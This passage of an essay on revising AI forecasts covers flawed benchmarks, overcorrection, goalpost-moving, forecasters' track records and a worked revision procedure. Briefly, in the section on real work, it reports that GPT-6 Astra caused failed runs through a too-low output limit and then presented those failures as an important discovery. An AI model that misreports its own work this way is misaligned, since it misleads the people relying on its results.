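*Overcorrection* means undoing more of an earlier update than the new information warrants. One kind is falling below the starting point when the news only weakens earlier support. In the Olympiad example, a forecaster who dropped to 15% in March would have overcorrected. Even if o3's score had become worthless as evidence, a fall from the starting 30% to 15% would be justified only if o3-mini's failures were 2.4 times as likely if no gold medal was coming as if one was. The failures were evidence in their own right, so they could in principle justify some fall below 30%, but evidence about a small model was too weak to justify one that large.

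Another kind of overcorrection is to doubt every benchmark because one proved easier than believed. For example, a forecaster who learns that FrontierMath was easier than its reputation might start to ignore good scores in programming and biology too.

A forecaster can also discount every test as soon as a system passes it. Each reason for doing so may sound plausible by itself, so this habit is harder to notice than a forecast that has obviously fallen too far.

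### When doubt should spread

Doubt about one test should spread to another if the same cause probably affects both. Suppose a system has passed two tests. As in earlier examples, the forecaster began by giving a 20% chance that the system can do original research and a 20% chance that each test is the easier kind. The first test then turns out to be the easier kind.

| What the forecaster thinks about the second test | Likelihood ratio of the second pass | Belief in the ability |
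|---|---|---|
| Its difficulty is unrelated to the first test's, so 20% likely to be easy | 3.3 | 55% |
| It may share the fault, so 60% likely to be easy | 2.0 | 42% |
| It is certainly easy too | 1.5 | 36% |
| Neither pass counts at all | 1 | 20% |

A shared fault can justify a large correction. But a forecaster who becomes certain that both tests were easy should stop at 36%, because systems with the ability still pass easy tests more often than systems without it.

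Contamination is the clearest shared cause. If a model has seen published solutions to one set of programming tasks, it has probably seen solutions to other tasks from the same public websites. So news that a model memorised its answers on SWE-bench Verified is a reason to check its score on any benchmark with public solutions, but not to doubt a test whose questions were written after the model's training ended.

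Announcements of mathematical discoveries also share some weaknesses. Besides unreported failures and forgotten earlier solutions, Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing partly on a lecture by Terence Tao, point out that developers often omit the cost, readers can't tell how much mathematicians guided the system, and different models rarely attempt the same problems. If one announced discovery turns out to have relied on heavy human guidance, a forecaster should treat other announcements more cautiously until their developers publish the details.

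But this caution should not extend to tests without the fault. For its October 2026 test, First Proof gave five AI systems 24 hours and no human help, and had 30 experts grade the anonymous proofs. Wrong answers could lose marks, which discouraged submitting doubtful proofs. A system built around GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten problems. The organisers then published the problems, the solutions and the referees' reports. The medallist's main complaints about FrontierMath were that a computer checked only the final answer and that outsiders couldn't see the problems. Neither complaint applies here, so a forecaster who distrusts FrontierMath for those reasons can still rely on this result.

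Faulty benchmarks are also common, so finding another should not surprise forecasters. In October 2026, Epoch AI published reviews of eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. Eight is a small sample, and a flaw can lower scores as well as raise them. Still, a forecaster whose estimates already allow for faults in most benchmarks has little reason to lower every other estimate each time someone finds another faulty benchmark.

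### The case for moving the goalposts

People accuse sceptics of *moving the goalposts* when they call a test important, watch an AI system pass it and then say it never mattered. Steve Newman defends the practice in *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 post on the blog Second Thoughts. He argues that people see the full size of some problems only after solving parts of them. Driverless cars did well in an American government competition in 2007, but most of the remaining difficulties emerged only over years of work on real roads. For example, pranksters disabled the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and one car drove into wet concrete.

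According to Newman, people in the early days of computing assumed that a machine would have to master thinking before it could play chess, because the only known chess players were people, who could also think about everything else. Programmers then wrote strong chess programs that searched through possible moves and could do nothing else. Newman saw the same pattern in GPT-4's high marks on an American school biology exam. Shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge were enough for an exam that almost everyone would once have said required substantial reasoning.

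The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind about chess in this way. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion Garry Kasparov, he told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

This inference is sound. The strength of a pass as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, and therefore on how often systems without the ability would pass. Before anyone has built such a system, that rate is a guess. Deep Blue showed that a system could pass without general intelligence, since anyone could see how it worked and that it was useless at everything else.

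The inference needs that extra information about the system, because a pass alone isn't enough to conclude that the test was easy. In the earlier example with an uncertain test, a pass raised the chance that the test was easy from 20% to 45%, but it raised the belief in the system's ability by the same amount. Both changes follow from the same result, so a sceptic who accepts the first should also accept the second.

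### The case against it

A forecaster who counts failures and explains away passes will end up sceptical whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a system a 20% chance of having an ability. Systems with it pass a test 60% of the time and systems without it pass 10% of the time. A failure should lower the estimate to 10% and a pass should raise it to 60%. The one-sided forecaster leaves it at 20% after a pass. Since a pass has a 20% chance, this forecaster can calculate before the test that the estimate will afterwards average

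0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%

A forecast of 20% can't be right if the forecaster already expects it to average 12% after the test. Repeating the mistake makes the error much larger. If the system takes ten independent tests of this kind, passing six and failing four, the forecast should end at 99.8%. A forecaster who ignores the passes but counts the failures ends at 1%.

Hofstadter dismissed chess as a test, but later evidence still changed his mind. In 2023 he said that language models had overturned his belief that human-level AI was far off.

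In 2023, Newman also described what made the tasks AI could then do unrepresentative. They needed no background information, so a new employee could do them in the first five minutes of a job, and a qualified person could finish each part in a few minutes without going back to revise. He compared a run of such successes to a tennis player winning one major tournament after another, which is impressive but wouldn't lead anyone to expect the player to win the Tour de France.

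Many later successes should have changed his view under these criteria. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved most of METR's day-long software tasks, and AI systems have since produced long proofs of famous conjectures. Nobody does such work in a few minutes without revising it. These successes are weaker evidence about background information, because a research problem in mathematics usually comes with a complete statement of what to prove, and most office work isn't so fully specified. Someone who held Newman's view in 2023 should therefore have given up much of the argument about revision but kept more of the argument about context.

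Newman's general conclusion has proved less accurate. He thought forecasts based on current abilities would always tend to be too optimistic, and he expected human-level AI to take decades, though he added that AI might master particular tasks unexpectedly quickly. Since then, forecasters who extrapolated from existing systems have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it.

### Predictable updating

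The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed a related error in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). People often find the dangers of advanced AI abstract until they see a more capable system, and then become more worried. Carlsmith argued that if they can foresee that change and think it would be justified, they should be more worried already. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks a test is out of reach this year, but knows from experience that AI systems usually come to pass such tests, should already expect a system to pass this one.

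A forecaster can still know which way a forecast will probably move, as long as a small chance of a large change in the other direction balances the likely small one. Forecasts of when an event will happen tend to follow this pattern. A quiet month makes early arrival slightly less likely, so the expected date slips a little, and occasionally a breakthrough brings it forward by years. A good forecast can therefore slip slightly many times in a row, but a series of large surprises in the same direction is harder to reconcile with good forecasting.

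How much more a forecaster should correct after several surprises depends on whether the surprises have separate causes. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five benchmarks a 20% chance of being solved within a year, and all five are solved. If the results were independent, the chance of this was about 1 in 3,000, and the forecaster should conclude that the starting estimates were badly wrong. If one new training method solved all five, the chance might have been close to 1 in 5, and the forecaster has had only one surprise.

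If a forecaster calls each of the five tests easy in hindsight and is right every time, the forecaster has a habit of overestimating how hard tests are. The forecaster should therefore expect the next test to be passed sooner, and should give that pass less weight than the test's apparent difficulty suggests.

### How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Since 2025, forecasters have mostly expected too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress that followed. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would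 have forecast well.

Todd's own forecasts were among those that underestimated progress. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most members of his forecasting panel expected. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but the score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

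The 40% FrontierMath score comes from the original version of the benchmark. The 94% almost certainly comes from the corrected version that Epoch AI released in June 2026, because the original answer key had too many errors for a model to score that high. On the corrected version, the best model of 2025 might have scored as much as 70%. If so, the gain during 2026 was smaller than it looks, and more of the progress had already happened in 2025. Todd's conclusion doesn't depend on the correction, because even on the original version, with all its errors, scores had passed his figure for the end of 2026 a year early.

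AI's progress on open problems in mathematics surprised people even more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at only 7%. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted such advances in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

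Two of Todd's explanations apply to how forecasters should treat a passed test. He hadn't expected models to master FrontierMath so quickly, and he had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. That was a sensible reason to discount FrontierMath, much like the medallist's, but he discounted it too much. He had also misread small scores. He now thinks that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%. The odds scale nearly agrees, since the first two steps each roughly double the odds, while going from 10% to 12% raises them by only 23%.

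Epoch AI's analysis of the survey of 421 forecasters gives a more balanced picture. The participants forecast FrontierMath accurately and also made these predictions for the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended problems in machine learning | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
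| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Share of Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were not typical, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Even so, they underestimated two benchmarks by more than ten points. Their forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified, where faulty tests may have lowered the scores. Epoch AI doubted that explanation at the time, because it estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were bad and models had collectively solved 87% of all the tasks. OpenAI's audit later found serious flaws in at least 16% of the tasks, so part of the apparent overestimate may have come from errors in the benchmark.

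Older records are also mixed. Most experts failed to foresee the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023, according to Planned Obsolescence. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones, and judged the predictions "just right" overall.

Some forecasters also claim to know more than they do. Carlini (2025), in *forecasting ai 2025 update*, asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027. One question was about the share of human competitors that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow, and overlapped so little, that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be. A forecaster who gave a narrow range and was then surprised by fast progress should widen the range as well as move it.

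Several things weaken the case that forecasters are always too slow. Many of Todd's examples share a period and a cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and many people expected it to return to its earlier pace. Todd's own revenue forecast was too high, although the result may still fall within his range. He and most others correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far. Striking failures are also easy to select afterwards. Someone who gives each of 50 events a 4% chance should expect two of them to happen.

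### Three revisions in one direction

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts three times in 2026. In April, it brought its medians for automated coding forward by more than a year. In August, Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts slightly, and in November they moved the date for AI that can replace the best human researchers to 2027. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

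Three revisions in a row don't prove that the starting forecasts were careless. Before 2026, the group had moved its dates later, and the August change was small. The November revision is more troubling because, less than three months earlier, the group's model had implied that the speed-up METR then reported was very unlikely. Lifland and colleagues treated this as a failure of the model and listed possible reasons, but couldn't settle on one.

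Lifland and colleagues might now be correcting too much. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters supported the new dates with several other calculations, whose results ranged from early 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so an error about that one company would affect nearly all of them. If METR later lowers its estimate, the forecasters should undo part of the November revision, but give the calculations that rest on other data the same weight as before.

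### Benchmark scores and real work

Sceptics have better evidence that high benchmark scores overstate how well AI does many ordinary jobs, even though forecasters have underestimated the scores themselves. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do and graded the results by the standard the organisation expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

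So two models with the same index score can differ widely in their usefulness to one employer, and their order may be different for another. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, although the model did badly at software engineering. A forecaster should therefore take the 17 points as a sign of how much the index leaves out, not as proof that one model is generally better at work.

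In an earlier round of Epoch AI's test, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the tested models. Claude Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart.

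Both of those models scored 65% in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same in November. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's newer model had gained several points on the benchmark index without improving on this work, while Anthropic's had improved on it by 17 points. A forecaster who ignored benchmark gains would have missed Anthropic's improvement, and one who assumed they carried over fully to this work would have expected OpenAI's model to improve too.

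Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. The models may have met the easier requirements first, and an employer would reject or revise all of this work. But a low rate of acceptable work is weak evidence that automation is far off. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements, and the work is acceptable only if it meets all of them.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Share of tasks done acceptably |
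|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 97% | 74% |

On these invented figures, a model that fails almost everything can need only two improvements of about 15 points each to do most of the work. The last improvements may take longest if the remaining requirements are the hardest. But Hong and colleagues had already dropped drawing basic charts from their test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. Epoch AI now uses AI for part of that job.

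## Deciding in advance how a result will be read

A forecaster who decides what a result means only after seeing it can easily explain away an unwelcome pass, or keep trusting a welcome one after someone finds a flaw in the test. Writing the interpretation down beforehand makes both harder, because the forecaster has to estimate how often systems with and without the ability would pass, before anyone knows which answer will be convenient.

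The forecaster in the earlier examples, who gives a system a 20% chance of being able to do original research, would write "60% if it passes, 10% if it fails" before the test. Someone who planned to dismiss a pass would have to write "20% if it passes, 10% if it fails", and could see that these average less than the 20% they started with. If the test later proves easy, the forecaster can correct the pass rates behind the original estimates.

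The forecaster may still learn something that changes the interpretation, and can check it by asking whether it would also have mattered if the result had gone the other way. An easy test makes a pass less impressive and a failure more damaging, so a forecaster who would have raised the point only after a pass is probably making an excuse.

### Burnham's predictions for the 2025 Olympiad

Shortly before the 2025 Olympiad, Burnham published an article for Epoch AI about what different results would mean. He called medals "a fickle metric", because the score needed for gold depends on how well the human contestants do, and people and AI systems find different problems hard. He thought even a gold medal for AlphaProof might show nothing new, because it might solve enough of the problems by long, tedious case-by-case analysis, as it had done with the hardest problem it solved in 2024. A gold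 or silver medal for a general language model would show that such models were getting better at proofs. The most interesting result would be a creative solution, because it would suggest that AI systems could go well beyond their training data.

| Prediction | Burnham's probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A language model solves three problems | 60% | Two models solved five each |
| A language model finds a creative solution, or solves Problem 3 or 6 | 5% | Both models solved Problem 3, by the obvious approach |
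| AlphaProof wins gold | 70% | A similar system from the company Harmonic solved the same five problems |
| AlphaProof shows impressive creativity | 5% | No AI system solved Problem 6, the only one that clearly demanded creativity |

The second prediction came true as written, but hardly in the way Burnham meant. Problem 3 is usually one of the two hardest, though this one was only medium difficulty on Chen's scale. Epoch AI also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, solved it in a MathArena test that gave it four tries, so the event Burnham had given a 5% chance didn't require a new model.

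Burnham did change one part of his interpretation. He had written that solving Problem 3 or 6 would be at least a leap forward in writing proofs, but afterwards he saw only incremental progress. This change passes the check above, because the problem would have been just as easy if the models had failed it, and the failure would then have looked worse. He had also said in advance that everyone would have to look at the particular problems. The forecast should still count as a miss, because forecasters who could reword questions afterwards could avoid ever recording one.

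A hypothetical calculation shows why the problem's number was a poor guide to its difficulty. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Problem 3 would be easy enough for a language model to solve half the time, and that otherwise a model had a 2% chance of solving it. The total chance of a solution is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.8%, and almost three-quarters of that comes from the case where the problem is easy. With these numbers, even before the contest, a solution to Problem 3 was more likely to mean that the problem was easy than that a model had made a breakthrough.

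A better forecasting question would have been whether a language model would solve a problem that Chen rated 35 or higher. Only Problem 6 qualified in 2025, so the answer would have been no. Since Chen's scale measures difficulty for people, the question could also have required a problem that no public model could solve. Neither condition is enough alone. Problem 1 was the easiest for people, but no public model that MathArena tested solved it.

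Creativity is harder to define, but Burnham suggested comparing AI solutions with the organisers' guide for graders, which lists the solutions they know. The 2024 guide listed seven solutions to the hardest problem AlphaProof solved, none of them like AlphaProof's. Burnham thought a solution missing from the guide would more likely be tedious than brilliant. People can disagree about whether a solution is creative, so a forecast about creativity should also name the person who will decide.

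### Reliability or new ability on FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) also set out in advance how to read a later score. The best model had solved 29% of the problems in a single run, but models had between them solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, at least once. If a later model reached 70%, gains on those 165 problems would show better reliability, while gains on the other 125 would show a meaningful advance in ability. A score of 70% means 203 problems, so a model that solved all 165 would still have to solve 38 that no model had solved before.

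The corrections of 2026 complicate this plan. The article allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, but Epoch AI later found fatal errors in about a third. Models probably failed some of the 125 problems only because the answer key was wrong. If a new model gets credit for one of these after the correction, older models might have deserved credit too. To apply the original interpretation, a forecaster should therefore regrade the old answers with the new key or count only the problems that didn't change.

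### A forecast for each outcome

The Forecasting Research Institute has turned this habit into a method for much larger questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) first interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Each person named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions and asked superforecasters to estimate the chance of extinction, the chance of each nearer-term event, and the chance of extinction if that event happens.

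The chance if the nearer event doesn't happen follows from these. In the running example, AI has a 15% chance of doing most AI research within two years, a pass has a 20% chance, and the forecast after a pass is 25%. The forecast after a failure must then be

(15% − 0.2 × 25%) / 0.8 = 12.5%

The main survey also detected impossible answers. For example, someone can't consistently give the event a 15% chance, a pass a 30% chance, and the event a 60% chance if there is a pass, because the chance of both a pass and the event is already 0.3 × 60% = 18%.

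A *conditional tree* links several nearer events in this way. For four of the most informative questions, the superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of yes and no answers, and estimated how likely each combination was and how likely extinction would be if it occurred. This takes much more work, but it avoids treating overlapping evidence as independent, because the forecaster has to say what two results would mean together.

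To measure a question's value, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how much of the uncertainty about the larger event its answer would remove on average. The uncertainty about an event with probability p is its *entropy*:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is one bit at 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. The next table applies the measure to the running example, using pass rates of 60% and 10% for the hard test and 90% and 60% for the easier one.

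| What the forecaster wants to know | Test | Uncertainty before | Average afterwards | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system have the ability? | Hard | 0.72 bits | 0.57 bits | 21% |
| Does the system have the ability? | Easier | 0.72 bits | 0.67 bits | 8% |
| Will the event happen within two years? | Hard | 0.61 bits | 0.60 bits | 2% |

Even a good test of ability may reveal little about the event. In the study, the most informative question for the superforecasters, about AI killing over a million people without an effective response, removed 6.3% of their uncertainty. A well-known bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 removed 0.27%. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting websites.

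Only eight superforecasters took part, and one person's strong opinion could decide a question's rank. The measure also shows what would change these people's minds, which may differ from what should change them. It is still useful for choosing which evidence to seek, because people choose badly without help. In an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, participants who could buy information bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones.

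### When the condition comes true

The condition in a conditional forecast can be met much sooner than forecasters expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 5. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

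A later trial tested practical skill more directly by giving 153 people with little experience eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Of those with AI models and the internet, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters beforehand to predict the results and say how these would affect their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median predictions were 27% with AI and 12% without.

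Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A fall is the right response from people who had overestimated how much AI would help, but the medians can't show whether each person changed their estimate as planned. The participants had also seen one another's forecasts, which may have influenced them.

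This group's median was only 0.3% before the trial results, even though o3 had already matched the virologists. The two surveys had different participants and defined the outbreak differently, so the lower figure doesn't prove that anyone abandoned a planned increase to 1.5%. But it raises the possibility that people change their forecasts more when they imagine a result than when it arrives. A forecaster can check for this by comparing the written plan with the actual revision and explaining any difference.

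### Small updates and large corrections

A forecaster who drops from 60% to 27% because of one flawed test may worry that good forecasters don't make such large changes. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people who forecast world events independently in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. They answered 481 questions and could revise their answers at any time. On average, they made two forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 20 percentage points when they revised.

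The researchers measured each person's habits on half the questions and their accuracy on the other half. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 0.5 for a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question.

| | Frequent updates | Infrequent updates |
|---|---|---|
| Small updates | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Large updates | 0.37 | 0.43 |

People who made small, frequent updates were the most accurate, but the small steps weren't the main cause. Their first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. People who updated often started no better than others but improved more as the question went on. When the researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts with updates 30% smaller, scores got up to 4% worse. Making updates 20% to 30% larger improved scores by 0.3%, and 65% of participants would have done better with larger updates.

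Atanasov and colleagues therefore warn against simply advising people to make small changes, and add that their results may not apply where news arrives in a few highly informative steps, as in clinical trials. An audit of an important benchmark is that kind of news. If the corrected pass rates justify a forecast of 27%, the forecaster should move to that forecast at once. Moving down a few points a month would mean publishing forecasts that the forecaster already expects to lower.

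A forecaster can depend less on any single test. Suppose the rise from 20% to 60% had come from four independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.57, instead of one with a ratio of 6. The forecast would then fall only to 49% if one result proved worthless, rather than back to 20%.

### A procedure for revising a forecast

Intelligence analysts have used similar precautions for decades. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Richards Heuer told them to consider what would follow if a critical piece of evidence were wrong, and to name future events that would show things were not going as expected. *Keeping an Open Mind* warns that analysts who can't think of anything that would change their minds may be too set in their views.

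In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 10% weight to a fast scenario, in which AI has a 60% chance of doing most AI research within two years, and a 90% weight to a slow scenario, in which the chance is 5%. The overall forecast is therefore 10.5%. Before a developer tests a new system on 200 programming tasks, the forecaster writes down how likely each range of scores is in each scenario.

| Score | Fast scenario | Slow scenario | Likelihood ratio |
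|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 15% | 65% | 0.23 |
| 60% to 69% | 25% | 20% | 1.25 |
| 70% or more | 60% | 15% | 4 |

1. **Log each milestone with its likelihood ratio.** The system passes 144 tasks, or 72%. The forecaster records the score, the version of the test and the ratio of 4, and raises the forecast to 22%. A later report that AI is speeding up work inside one company has a ratio of 1.5 and gets its own entry. The forecast is now 27%.
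2. **When news of a flaw arrives, establish its direction.** Auditors review every solution. They reject 24 that passed lenient tests and accept four that unfair tests had failed. The errors run both ways, but the corrected score is lower: 124 tasks, or 62%.
3. **Recompute the ratio.** The table already gives 1.25 for a score of 62%, so the forecaster doesn't have to invent a figure under the influence of the news. The odds of the fast scenario go from 0.67 to 0.67 × 1.25 / 4 = 0.21.
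4. **Identify which scenarios relied on the result.** According to the log, the score changed only the weight of the fast scenario. The dates within each scenario came from other evidence, so they stay the same. The new forecast is 14.5%.
5. **Make a fresh forecast without the benchmark.** Starting from 10% and using only the company report, the fast scenario gets 14% and the event 13%. The corrected score is still slightly favourable, so the revised forecast should be a little higher than this, and it is. A colleague who hasn't seen the revised figure could make the fresh forecast more independently.
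6. **Check that the result lies between the starting point and the old forecast, or say why not.** The revised 14.5% lies between 10.5% and 27%.

| | Weight of the fast scenario | Chance of the event within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 10.5% |
| After the score of 72% | 31% | 22% |
| After the company report | 40% | 27% |
| After the correction | 17% | 14.5% |
| Fresh forecast without the benchmark | 14% | 13% |

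A forecaster who made only half the correction in log-odds, as people did with the coloured balls, would stop at 20%. One who went back to 10.5% would discard the company report, even though it had nothing to do with the test.

The last check can fail for a good reason. If the auditors had lowered the score to 55%, the ratio would have been 0.23 and the forecast would have fallen to 7%, below where it started. The forecaster could defend that figure by pointing to the table, written before anyone had taken the test, which listed a score below 60% as evidence for the slow scenario.
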